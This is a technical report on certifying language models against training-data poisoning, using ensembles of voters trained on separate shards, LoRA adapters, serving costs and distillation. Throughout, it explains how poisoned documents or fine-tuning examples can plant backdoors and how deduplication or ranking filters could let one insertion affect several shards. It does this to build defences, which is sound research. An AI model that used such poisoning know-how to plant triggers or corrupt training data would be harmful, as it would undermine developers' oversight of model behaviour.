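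Certifying against 40,000 documents is out of reach. Dividing the original corpus would leave each voter with about 2.6 million words. A model with 160,000 parameters could not store four numbers for each token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Full-quality voters would need nearly seven times all the text on the web, so training on all of it four times would still not be enough. This shortage of text is a more lasting obstacle than the compute, which is about three times what Grok 4 took. That is far more than any known training run has used, but it could become possible within a few years, since Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

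### What the shards still have in common

The certificate is valid only if each inserted document can affect only one shard. Several steps in preparing a pretraining corpus process the corpus as a whole, and most of them break this condition unless the developer changes them.

Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, such as 8,192 tokens. The figures in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) suggest that a typical web document has a few hundred tokens, so one sequence may contain a dozen or more documents. If the developer assigned finished sequences to the shards, one inserted document would shift the boundaries of every later sequence and could change nearly every shard. So the developer must assign documents to shards first and then cut sequences separately within each shard. Long documents must also be assigned whole, because the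 pieces of a 40,000-token document could land in five different shards, and the attacker would then corrupt five voters with one document.

Removing duplicates is more dangerous because it involves comparing documents across the whole corpus. An attacker could publish a slightly altered copy of a real page. If the software kept the copy and deleted the original from another shard, one insertion would change two shards. Some software removes repeated paragraphs instead of whole pages, so a single page made of paragraphs copied from hundreds of others could cause deletions in hundreds of shards and invalidate the certificate.

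Removing duplicates separately within each shard avoids this, but copies in different shards remain. If the developer assigns documents by hashing their full text, identical copies land in the same shard, so a poisoned page that 300 other sites copied word for word would affect only one voter. If the developer hashes the web address instead, an edited page stays in its shard, but those 300 copies could reach 300 shards. The developer has to decide which of these attacks is more likely. Copies with small differences would scatter across shards under either method, and each would count towards the poisoning budget.

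A quality filter is safe if it applies a fixed rule to each document, such as a minimum length, because an inserted document then can't affect whether another is kept. But many developers rank documents and keep the highest-ranked ones. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best results came from discarding about half of the deduplicated documents. Under such a rule, as with a corpus of fixed size, an inserted document can push out a clean one from another shard, so it counts as two changes. A fixed minimum score would solve this. If the score comes from a model, that model must also have trained only on trusted text, because otherwise the poison could change its scores for any number of documents. The same applies to a model that rewrites the training text.

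The developer could fit a separate filter on each shard, but separate tokenizers would make voting difficult. One tokenizer might treat "ammonia" as a single token while another splits it into three, so the voters could not vote on the next token. All voters therefore need the same tokenizer, fitted on text the attacker could not influence. The developer should also choose settings such as the learning rate and the proportions of different kinds of text without using the untrusted corpus.

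After pretraining, the voters need further training before they can act as assistants. SmolLM3 used 37.5 billion distinct tokens for this stage, and splitting that many among 501 voters would leave about 75 million for each. The developer could instead give all the data to every voter, but then the certificate holds only if all of that data is trustworthy.

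## How far do small adapters on a shared model cut the cost?

An operator who trusts the pretraining data can avoid most of these costs by starting every voter from the same pretrained base and splitting only the fine-tuning data among them. If the operator also freezes the base's weights and trains only a small adapter for each voter, the base can be stored once instead of 500 times.

### How an adapter works

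Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the adapters that Ghitu and Wicker used. The name is short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists mainly of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that the model multiplies its inputs by. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in these tables. With LoRA, each matrix W stays fixed, and training adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

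If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and R columns, and A has R rows and k columns. The number R is called the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B, which together contain

R(d + k)

numbers, compared with d × k in W. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns and a rank of 8, that is 32,768 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. B starts at zero, so an adapted model is at first identical to the base.

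A correction of this form can't change the matrix in every possible way, because each of its columns is a mixture of the same R patterns. Hu, Shen and colleagues found that this restriction did little harm. They adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to turn questions into database queries. An adapter with 4.7 million weights got 73.4% of the queries right, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. Even a rank of one worked about as well as a rank of 64. They warn that a small rank may not be enough for some tasks, such as one in a different language from the pretraining text.

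### What 500 adapters save

Ghitu and Wicker built their largest ensemble on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* lists 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The calculation below assumes a common design with four square attention matrices and three 2,048 by 8,192 feed-forward matrices in each layer. A rank-8 adapter then needs 4 × 32,768 + 3 × 81,920 = 376,832 weights per layer, or about 6 million across the 16 layers. The table leaves out the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back, and assumes two bytes per weight.

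| | Full fine-tuning | Rank-8 adapters | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained per voter | 1.07 billion | 6.0 million | 178 times |
| Storage for one voter | 2.1 GB | 12 MB | 178 times |
| Storage for 500 voters, including the base | 1,070 GB | 8.2 GB | 131 times |
| Multiplications per training token | 3.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 1.5 times |

The storage depends on the rank. *PLoRA* (2025), which describes a system for training many adapters at once, searched ranks from 8 to 128. At rank 128, the 500 adapters would take about 96 GB instead of 6 GB, still less than a tenth of what 500 full copies need.

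Adapters also save memory during training. Adam, the usual program for adjusting weights, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), this takes three times as much memory as loading the weights alone. With adapters, Adam needs these averages for only 6 million weights. For GPT-3, Hu, Shen and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saving can be much smaller, because training also stores intermediate results for the text being processed. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), adapters lowered peak memory by about 40% for small batches and about 15% for large ones.

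The arithmetic shrinks much less. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, counts the multiplications for a square matrix with N rows and columns. For each training token, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to compute the matrix's output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how to change the weights. An adapter avoids only the last of these. The text still has to pass through the whole base, and the error has to travel back through it to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Training A and B adds 6NR multiplications, so the cost relative to full fine-tuning is

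(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

With N = 2,048 and R = 8, this comes to 67.4%.

Real training times vary around this figure, and adapters do not always make training faster. On GPT-3, they raised the speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, which shortened training by about 25%. In the 2024 measurements, training with adapters processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning. Those adapters covered every matrix in the layers, while the GPT-3 adapters covered only some of the attention matrices. Many small extra multiplications probably use a GPU less efficiently than a few large ones.

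Splitting the fine-tuning data does not increase the total computation either, because each example still trains only one voter. In a separate experiment with 20 shards, Ghitu and Wicker trained a single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 voters for 250, so both designs took 5,000 steps in total.

### The saving from the pretrained base

By far the largest saving comes from pretraining only one model. Ai2 puts the compute for OLMo 2 1B at about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, most of it for pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. Pretraining 500 such models on separate text would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 2,000 trillion tokens. Ghitu and Wicker report that 500 adapters can be trained and deployed in under two hours on one GPU, or about 14 seconds each. Even a GPU that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would complete about 7 × 10¹⁸ in two hours, roughly 1/5,000 of the compute used to train OLMo 2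 1B.

Even without adapters, this ensemble would have been quick to train. Going by the arithmetic, fully fine-tuning all 500 voters might have taken three hours instead of two. Training is quick because the base model already has most of the necessary skills, so 100 examples are enough to make a useful voter. Levine and Feizi's image classifiers benefited in the same way from sharing a network that had already learned to recognise visual features.

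Adapters are also large enough for shards of this size. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and do worse only when the data contains more information than the adapter can store. Earlier research cited in its article found that a network can store about two bits per weight, and language datasets contain roughly one bit per token. An adapter with 6 million weights could therefore store about 12 million bits, while a shard of 100 examples with 5,000 tokens each would contain about half a million bits.

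The adapters need to cover the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned less than adapters that covered the feed-forward matrices, even when a higher rank gave them as many weights. Adapting only the attention matrices of OLMo 2 1B would shrink each adapter from 6 million weights to 2.1 million, but would probably produce weaker voters.

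Adapters train so quickly that fine-tuning data becomes the limit on certifying against larger numbers of insertions. At 14 seconds each, the 80,001 voters needed to certify against 40,000 insertions would take about 13 days to train on one GPU, and their adapters would fit in a terabyte. But at 100 examples per shard, they would need 8 million examples, and Toucan, the collection of tool-use examples that Ghitu and Wicker drew on, has about 1.5 million.

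### Five hundred voters that choose tools

Ghitu and Wicker tested this design on an assistant that answers requests by calling external software, such as a payment service. A poisoned assistant might call the wrong tool, which could do more damage than a badly worded sentence. They kept the 50,000 Toucan examples that involved the 150 most common tools and split them into 500 shards of 100. Each voter started from Ai2's instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B and learned a rank-8 adapter from its own shard.

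In one design, the adapters covered all 16 layers. In the other, each voter adapted only the last three layers, and the first 13 stayed unchanged from the base model. An answer counted as correct if the assistant called the right tool. For the certificates, every other valid tool call counted as harmful.

| | Untuned base | Adapters in all 16 layers | Adapters in the last 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
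| Requests with the right tool | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median radius | not applicable | 249 | 163 |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 0.3 seconds | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds |

The 150 seconds is 500 voters times 0.3 seconds each, because a single GPU ran them one after another. Ghitu and Wicker point out that running them in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but this takes far more hardware.

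The three-layer design was up to 5.9 times faster. Its voters are identical in the first 13 layers, so the GPU can run those layers once per request and the last three layers 500 times. That takes 13 + 3 × 500 = 1,513 layer computations instead of 8,000, or 5.3 times fewer. The rest of the speed-up may come from loading and applying fewer adapters.

The speedup considerably reduced both accuracy and agreement among the voters. A radius of 163 means the winning tool led by about 326 votes out of 500, so it received between about 326 and 413 votes, depending on how the others were spread.

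The difference between the two designs could matter to an operator who buys fine-tuning data from contractors. If each contractor may supply at most 200 examples, a radius of 249 covers everything one dishonest contractor could add, but a radius of 163 does not. Neither covers two contractors working together if both supply the maximum. Both radii are well above the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 through fine-tuning.

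### What the radius of 249 means

Ghitu and Wicker describe the median radius as resistance to poisoning of 0.5% of the training data, which is the limit of 1/(2m) for shards of m = 100 examples. The experiment adds evidence that the voters agree, since at most a handful of the 500 can have chosen a different tool for the median request.

The paper's abstract describes an attacker who modifies examples, but its formal definition of the budget counts examples added or removed. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, so a radius of 249 covers only 124 alterations, unless altered examples always stay in their shards.

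Ghitu and Wicker's way of dividing the data may ensure this. A hash would produce shards of varying sizes, most with between 80 and 120 examples. If every shard has exactly 100, they must have used another method, such as cutting a list into equal parts. The certificate would then cover 249 edits, but a single insertion near the top of the list could invalidate it.

The experiment also doesn't show how much accuracy an operator would lose by using the certified ensemble. The ensemble reaches 67%, compared with 40% for the untuned base. But an operator with 50,000 examples would normally train one model on all of them, and Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of such a model. If it reached 70%, the ensemble would be only three points less accurate, but if it reached 90%, the ensemble would make more than three times as many mistakes.

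Ghitu and Wicker report the radii and the accuracy separately, so the share of requests that were both correct and certified is unknown. At least half of the requests had a radius of 249 or more and 67% were correct, so between 17% and 67% met both conditions. For the three-layer design, the range at a radius of 163 is 4% to 54%. The true figures are probably well above the minimum, because voters tend to agree more on easy requests. But an operator who wants to let the assistant make payments needs to know how often it is wrong despite a large radius, and these results don't rule out that this happens often.

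### Why the voters agreed

Some of the voters' agreement probably comes from the shared base. Because B starts at zero, all 500 voters are the same model before training. Untrained, they would agree on every request and have the largest possible radius, with an accuracy of 40%. They can disagree only because of what they learn from their shards, and 100 examples may not change them much.

The number of tools supports the same conclusion. If the 150 tools were equally common and each example used one of them, about half of the shards would contain no example of any given tool. The voters trained on those shards would depend on what the base model had already learned and on any description of the tool in the request. In practice, some tools are more common than others. A tool that appears in 5% of the examples would be missing from fewer than 1% of the shards, and the median request may well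 involve a common tool.

But the shared base can't explain all of the agreement. Accuracy rose from 40% to 67%, so most voters must have learned similar things from different examples. They may have learned mainly how to write a valid tool call, which almost any 100 examples would show. Voters in the three-layer design agreed less, even though they had fewer weights to change and shared 13 layers exactly. In the 20-shard experiment on preference data, the voters also shared a base, but they were unanimous on the first token for fewer than half of the prompts.

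The certificate is valid whatever made the voters agree, but the reason matters for predicting how well the method would work on other tasks. If they agreed because the base model could already pick a plausible tool for a request, margins would be smaller on a task that depends on facts found only in the fine-tuning data, perhaps a company's internal rules for approving refunds. Each voter would be trained only on the rules in its own shard, so its answers to requests covered by other rules would be guesses.

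An operator could check this on existing voters by grouping test requests according to how many shards contain the correct tool. If the margins stay large for tools missing from most shards, the agreement comes mainly from the shared base model. If the margins fall sharply for those tools, the voters depend on their shards, and rare tools will have weak certificates.

### Poison in the base

The certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 1B on about 4 trillion tokens, followed by a further 50 billion and several rounds of training on instructions and preferences, and all 500 voters inherit whatever the base model learned from this data. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents like those in the gibberish experiment, they would make up about 0.00001% of the tokens. When a request contained the backdoor's trigger, the voters might all give the attacker's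 answer, and the ensemble would then report the largest possible radius for it. The certificate would still be correct, because no small change to the 50,000 fine-tuning examples would have altered the answer. Fine-tuning might weaken such a backdoor, but the certificate does not guarantee this. An operator worried about poisoned pretraining data still faces the cost of splitting the pretraining corpus, which adapters do not reduce.

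### Adapters built for deleting data

Other researchers have trained adapters on separate shards so they can delete data. When a person asks a company to remove their data, the company may also have to remove that data's influence from the model. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed splitting the training data into shards, training one model on each, and combining their answers. To delete an example, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This design, called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), has the same basic structure as a partition ensemble.

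*Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) gives the compute needed for fine-tuned language models. With n shards, each model takes 1/n of the compute needed to train one model on all the data. A deletion requires repeating half of one shard's training run on average, since training can resume from a copy saved just before the deleted example came up. But answering a question takes n times as much compute as it would with a single model.

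*DP2Unlearning* (2025), by contrast, lists higher training costs and a weaker ensemble among the disadvantages of using more shards. With n shards, each model takes 1/n as much computation to train, so the total need not rise, but each additional model adds some fixed costs, such as setting up its training run. The loss of quality is harder to avoid, and the image classifiers also got worse as their shards shrank.

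The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that methods like SISA are rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training software and much more storage. Adapters largely remove the storage problem, since 500 of them take up only about three times as much space as the base matrices they modify. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) made SISA more efficient for language tasks by training fewer parameters for each shard.

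In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) went further by cutting each shard into slices and training the adapters in different layers on different slices, in a fixed order. If someone asks to delete an example, the company switches off the adapters trained on that example's slice or later in the order, and the rest keep working. To keep more of the model usable, they trained several versions of each model with the slices in different orders. Like Ghitu and Wicker's certificate, their guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

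Over 1,000 deletions from CIFAR-10, this method was 25 times as fast as retraining a single model after each request, and 2.8 times as fast as SISA. SISA was therefore about nine times as fast as full retraining.

Training in slices did not noticeably reduce quality when the models still learned from the whole dataset. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 63.5 over eight benchmarks with slices and 63.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 60.8 with slices and 61.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. These scores do not show how dividing the data among hundreds of voters would affect quality. The experiment that tracked accuracy as deletions accumulated used only five shards.

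Fast deletion is a useful addition to the certificate for an operator worried about poisoning. If the operator finds a poisoned example in Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble, retraining one adapter removes it completely and takes about 14 seconds. If the operator finds 249 poisoned examples in 249 different shards, retraining those adapters would take about an hour.

Some deletion systems also avoid running many models, but a partition ensemble can't do the same. *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2024) describes a recommendation system with four shards of 256 examples. The system trains one adapter per shard, then merges the adapters, giving more weight to those that perform well. After merging, it answers as quickly as a single model.

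A company that merges its adapters can still remove all trace of an example by retraining the affected adapter and merging again. But merging does not work for certification, because the proof has to assume that an attacker with one poisoned example fully controls one adapter. That adapter would get only one vote in an ensemble, but if the weights are averaged, its extreme values can change the merged model as much as the attacker likes, however many clean adapters there are. The adapters can share one stored base model, but the operator has to keep them separate and collect a vote from each one for every answer.

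## What does it cost to run the ensemble for every answer?

Splitting a dataset among more voters need not increase the compute used for training. But every question goes to every voter, so if the voters stay the same size, the compute per answer grows with the number of voters, S. Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed their 500 adapters in less than two hours of GPU time. At 150 seconds per answer, the same GPU would take two hours to produce 48 answers.

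Smaller voters can reduce the computation needed for each answer. If a developer splits a pretraining corpus among 501 voters with 26 million parameters each, the ensemble has 13 billion parameters in total, and a vote on one token takes about as much computation as one token from a single 13-billion-parameter model. With the stronger 164-million-parameter voters, it takes about six times as much. Adapters don't allow this reduction, because each voter has to run the whole base model.

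### The number of passes

A language model produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. For S voters and an answer of T tokens, the running cost is

S × T × C

where C is the cost of running one voter once. With 501 voters, a 300-token answer takes 150,300 forward passes instead of 300. Each voter also has to read the prompt for itself, because its adapter changes the intermediate results.

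The voters can work on the same token in parallel, but they all continue from the winning token, so none can start the next one until the operator has counted the votes. Each of the 300 tokens therefore takes at least as long as the slowest voter needs to produce it. Ghitu and Wicker consider the hardware for 500 parallel voters impractical for real-time answers.

The operator could avoid the waiting by letting each voter write its whole answer alone and comparing the answers afterwards. Ghitu and Wicker's appendix describes stability checks this way, with each voter generating its answer only once. The certificate remains valid, since one poisoned example still changes only one voter's answer. But a voter that picks a different word early on continues with a different sentence, so the votes on later words split and the winning words may not fit together.

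Voting on less text reduces the computation further. If the bank's assistant makes its decision in a ten-token tool call, the ensemble needs only 5,010 passes to vote on that call. A single model can write the surrounding explanation if errors there would do no harm.

The operator can also stop once the remaining voters could not change the result. With 1,002 voters and a required radius of 250, 752 unanimous votes are enough, because the margin would be 502 even if the other 250 chose the same rival answer. With 501 voters, the operator has to consult all of them to certify the same radius.

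### Voting on phrases

Ghitu and Wicker also let each voter write a phrase of m tokens and vote on the whole phrase. With m = 5, the voters wait for each other 60 times instead of 300 during a 300-token answer. Each voter still writes 300 tokens, so a stability certificate needs as much computation as before.

For validity, they do count a saving. To test whether poison could produce a known harmful sentence, they give each voter the prompt and the start of that sentence, ask for the next token, and repeat this for every token. Checking m tokens at a time reduces the cost to

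S × T × C / m

C is the cost of one call to a voter. Each call now produces m tokens instead of one, so the real saving may be smaller. In the experiments, five-token phrases gave similar guarantees to single tokens.

The operator could save at least as much without using phrases, because the harmful sentence is known in advance. A voter can process the whole sentence in one forward pass and predict the next token at every position, as language models do during training.

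Voting on longer phrases scatters the votes and shrinks the stability radius. Suppose that 90% of 501 voters choose the same word at each step, the rest choose one alternative, and their choices at different steps are independent. A vote on one word splits 451 to 50, for a stability radius of 200. With five-word phrases, the leading phrase gets about 296 votes and the runner-up 33, so the radius falls to 131. With 20-word phrases, the leading phrase gets about 61 votes and the radius is 26. In a word-by-word vote, a voter that loses on one word continues from the winning word and can agree with the others again. In a phrase vote, a voter that differs on even one word does not count toward the leading phrase. Real voters probably disagree mostly at a few uncertain words, so their votes would scatter more slowly as phrases get longer.

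### Many adapters on one server

Running voters one at a time wastes much of a GPU's capacity. To produce a token, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single text. If it processes texts in a batch, it can fetch the weights once for all of them.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, applied this to texts that need different adapters. When an adapted matrix multiplies an input x, the result is

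(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The server computes Wx for the whole batch in one operation, then adds B(Ax) for each text using that text's own adapter. The voters share the storage and fetching of the base weights but not the arithmetic, because x differs between voters after the first adapted layer.

The voters also need separate KV caches, which store intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them. For a model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, like OLMo 2 1B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token if the attention matrices are square. With a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer, 501 voters need about 53 GB for their caches, compared with 6 GB for their adapters and 2 GB for the base. If the adapters cover only the last three layers, the voters can share the cache for the first 13 layers, which reduces the memory for caches to about 10 GB.

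Processing texts in batches saves considerable time. *Punica* (2023), which describes another server for many adapters, reports that increasing the batch from one text to 32 increased a layer's running time by only 72% when the texts had 512 tokens. The benefit was smaller for longer texts because the GPU has to process each text's cache separately.

S-LoRA's best-known result doesn't apply directly to an ensemble, which needs all its adapters for every token. A server with a 7-billion-parameter model handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, but most of the 2,000 were idle at any moment, and the server kept them in main memory until a request needed them. If an ensemble's adapters do not fit on one GPU beside the caches, the operator has to spread the voters over several GPUs, and *InfiniLoRA* (2026) points out that each GPU needs its own copy of the base model.

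In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of active adapters affects the time per token step. They processed 256 texts together on an H100 GPU using vLLM, a widely used serving program. Going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time from 21.91 to 48.82 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 35.72 to 80.04 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Much of this extra time was avoidable. vLLM reserved enough GPU work for each adapter to process all 256 texts, even if only one or two texts used that adapter. Li and colleagues' fix, GridTrim, reserves only what the busiest adapter needs. GridTrim alone multiplied throughput by 2.33 for the smaller model and 2.44 for the larger, without skipping any adapter computation. It should suit ensembles well because each voter handles only one text per question.

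The table applies measured throughputs to the 150,300 tokens that 501 voters generate for a 300-token answer. For the GridTrim rows, the throughput is the vLLM throughput multiplied by the reported speed-up.

| Server | GPU | Model size (parameters) | Active adapters | Tokens per second | GPU time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Punica* | A100 | 7 billion | 32 | 1,044 | 144 seconds |
| *Punica* | A100 | 13 billion | 32 | 693 | 217 seconds |
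| vLLM | H100 | 3 billion | 128 | 2,790 | 54 seconds |
| vLLM | H100 | 7 billion | 128 | 1,650 | 91 seconds |
| vLLM with GridTrim | H100 | 3 billion | 128 | about 6,500 | 23 seconds |
| vLLM with GridTrim | H100 | 7 billion | 128 | about 4,030 | 37 seconds |

These are rough estimates, because no one ran an ensemble in these tests and the typical answers were shorter than 300 tokens. The H100 rows also assume that the server works on several questions at once to keep its batches full.

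Using more GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total GPU time. Sixteen A100s, each running about 32 of the 7-billion-parameter voters, could finish an answer in about nine seconds, using 144 seconds of GPU time in total. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, the answer that takes 54 seconds to compute costs about 4.5 cents.

Without a fix like GridTrim, an ensemble's answer takes more computing time than 501 ordinary answers, because ordinary requests can share a few adapters while each voter uses a different one. Based on Li and colleagues' step times for the smaller model, each text then takes about 2.2 times as much computing time, so the ensemble's answer takes as much as about 1,100 ordinary answers.

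Further improvements to the arithmetic may not help much. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports cutting the GPU time that a single adapter adds to each token from 1.9 milliseconds with vLLM to 0.4. But with 32 adapters, its throughput was only 5% to 9% higher than vLLM's best on seven of nine combinations of GPU and model.

### Speed-ups that can invalidate the certificate

Some faster servers combine information from all the adapters, which a partition ensemble must not do. Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, approximate every adapter's correction as

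BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

where all adapters share the large matrices U and V, and only the small matrix Σᵢ belongs to adapter i. With this compression, a server with over 1,000 adapters kept 80% of the throughput of a single one. But the method fits U and V to all the adapters together, so one poisoned shard could change U and V and, through them, every voter. The certificate would no longer hold.

The operator could instead fit U and V to adapters trained only on trusted data, and then compute each Σᵢ from its own adapter. Compressing each adapter separately would also be safe, and *LoRAForge* (2026) mentions existing methods that do this without retraining.

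Li and colleagues gain further speed by switching off a text's adapter partway through the answer. Together with GridTrim, this raised throughput 2.56 and 3.02 times, while accuracy fell by 1.82 percentage points on average. In an ensemble, the rule for switching off a voter's adapter could depend only on that voter's shard and on trusted data. Voters with their adapters off would agree more, but only because they would all be the same base model.

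### Training one student on the ensemble's answers

Distillation avoids almost all of the GPU time needed to run the ensemble for every answer. The operator has the ensemble answer a set of prompts, then trains a single model, the student, to give the same answers. At 54 seconds of GPU time each, answering 10,000 prompts would take the ensemble 150 hours. The student would then need no more GPU time per answer than an ordinary model.

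The radius formula implies that distillation can preserve the certificate, though this is an inference, not a published theorem. Suppose the operator chooses the distillation prompts without using the untrusted data, and every answer from the ensemble has a stability radius of at least r. Then any training set within r changes of the one used would have produced the same answers. If the student also starts from a trusted model and its training is deterministic, it would have the same weights.

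Such a student has a certified radius of r on every prompt, including prompts with triggers that the ensemble never saw. This is an advantage over the ensemble, which has to count votes on each new prompt. But the prompt with the smallest radius sets the student's radius, so a single tied vote can reduce it to zero.

Full-length answers are unlikely to meet this condition. In experiments with 20 voters, Ghitu and Wicker certified the first token against one poisoned example for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, they certified only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example. Short labels, such as the name of a tool, are more likely to meet the condition.

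If the operator discards prompts with weak margins and trains the student on the rest, poison can influence which prompts are discarded. Suppose an operator with 501 voters keeps only prompts with a radius of at least 100. A vote of 351 to 150 has a radius of exactly 100, so the operator keeps that prompt. If an attacker flips one vote, the count becomes 350 to 151, the radius falls to 99, and the operator drops the prompt. The ensemble's answer is the same, but the student trains on different data, and there is no general way to bound how much that changes a neural network.

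The argument would still work if no prompt had a margin within 2r votes of the cut-off. But for r = 100, that requires a gap of 400 votes around the cut-off in an ensemble of 501.

It may be better to keep the weak prompts and train several students. If w prompts have a radius below r, poisoning within radius r can change at most w labels. The operator can divide the prompts among 2w + 1 students by hashing each prompt, so each changed label affects only one student. When all the students agree, their answer keeps the radius r. With three weak prompts, seven students are enough. But if 5% of 10,000 prompts are weak, the operator needs 1,001 students, more than the original number of voters.

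Validity certificates do not carry over to a student, because poison can still change which harmless answer wins, and so change the student's training data. Harmless-looking data can also carry unwanted behaviour. In *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026), some models learned a preference for pandas or eagles from number sequences that never mentioned the animals.

### Distillation from several data suppliers

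Narang and colleagues tested distillation as a defence for developers who buy fine-tuning data from several suppliers. They trained a separate copy of the same base model, called a teacher, on each supplier's dataset. The teachers then jointly generated new answers to the suppliers' prompts, using a rule that favours tokens they agree on. Finally, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on these answers.

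One rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The other starts from the base model's probabilities and changes a token's probability only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes.

The table compares the teachers' joint answers with the student's. In the first two experiments, both teachers learned to end answers with a joke, and each also had an unwanted habit of its own. In the other experiments, most teachers learned to give bad medical advice. The first row uses the lowest-probability rule, and the other rows use the base-relative rule.

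| Unwanted behaviour | Teachers | Wanted behaviour, teachers → student | Unwanted behaviour, teachers → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening words | 2 | 95.3% → 94.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Preference for an animal | 2 | 88.3% → 86.2% | 1.56 → 0.55 points above the base |
| Bad medical advice, taught to 3 of 4 teachers | 4 | 86.9% → 86.7% | 3.8% → 2.5% |
| Bad medical advice, taught to 5 of 6 teachers | 6 | 78.4% → 63.4% | 1.6% → 3.8% |

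The wanted behaviour was recognising what a user wanted in the third row and the joke again in the fourth. The student closely matched its teachers in the first three experiments but did worse on both measures in the last. Narang and colleagues caution that distillation may not explain all of this difference, because they did not run the student and teachers under fully matched conditions.

Narang and colleagues do not list a certificate among their contributions. They argue that a budget counted in examples does not fit their problem, because a dishonest supplier can poison everything it sends. Their design also does not meet the conditions for certifying a student, because the prompts come from the suppliers.

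The lowest-probability rule is also weak against an attacker who fully controls one teacher. Suppose the other teachers give "hold" 99% and "release" 1%, while the attacker's teacher gives "release" 100%. The lowest probabilities are 0% for "hold" and 1% for "release", so "release" becomes certain after rescaling. Under the base-relative rule, the attacker could cancel what the other teachers had learned about these two words, but that would only return the words' scores to the base model's.

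A partition ensemble can also certify against a number of dishonest suppliers, instead of a number of poisoned examples, if the operator puts all of each supplier's data in the same shard. A dishonest supplier can then corrupt only one model, however many examples it poisons. Three models that all agree are enough to certify an answer against one such supplier, at about three times the running cost of a single model, provided the supplier cannot pose as two companies.

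## Can a sharper certificate do with fewer models?

An ensemble needs at least (2r + 1)/μ voters to certify r changes, so using fewer voters means changing part of that formula. Some methods get a larger margin μ from the same votes. Others certify a batch of prompts together, or prove that changing a voter's output takes more than one poisoned example. An operator can also let r count data suppliers instead of examples, as in the ensemble with one shard per supplier.

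### Asking for a second choice

In an ordinary vote, models that choose neither of the two leading answers don't widen the margin between them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these models by adding a second round, in which every model chooses between the top two answers from the first. This requires no extra training, because a classifier already scores every possible answer and the operator only has to check which of the two scores is higher. A language model also scores every token in its vocabulary.

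In the earlier example, the answers A, B, C and D received 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, which certifies four or five changes. If 20 of the 30 models that chose C or D rank A above B, A wins the run-off by 60 to 40. The attacker then has to change 10 or 11 votes for B to win the run-off.

The certificate also has to cover two other attacks. The attacker could keep A out of the run-off by lifting both B and C above it. Moving ten of A's votes to C leaves A, B and C tied at 30, so this also takes 10 or 11 changes. Or the attacker could get C into the run-off in place of B. That takes only five or six changes, but C then has to beat A. If A would also beat C and D by at least 60 to 40, this attack needs at least ten changes as well. The run-off therefore roughly doubles the radius, from four or five to nine or ten.

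### Overlapping shards

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into kd small buckets and trains kd voters on d buckets each. Each voter still learns from 1/k of the data, as in a partition ensemble with k voters, but each bucket goes to d voters instead of one.

One poisoned example can therefore corrupt d voters, but there are also d times as many voters. The method helps because the attacker can't pick those d voters individually. With d = 16, an example that reached 16 supporters of the winner could close the gap to the rival by 32 votes. If four of the 16 already vote for the rival, the attacker gains nothing from them, and the gap closes by only 24. The certificate adds up the damage from the worst buckets. Wang and colleagues show that, for the same vote shares, this total never exceeds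 the damage allowed for in the ordinary certificate.

The extra voters take much longer to train. On one GPU, Rezaei and colleagues needed about three hours to train 250 ordinary voters on CIFAR-10 and about 47 hours for the overlapping design with d = 16. Each answer also requires running 16 times as many voters, which would take a lot of compute if the voters were language models.

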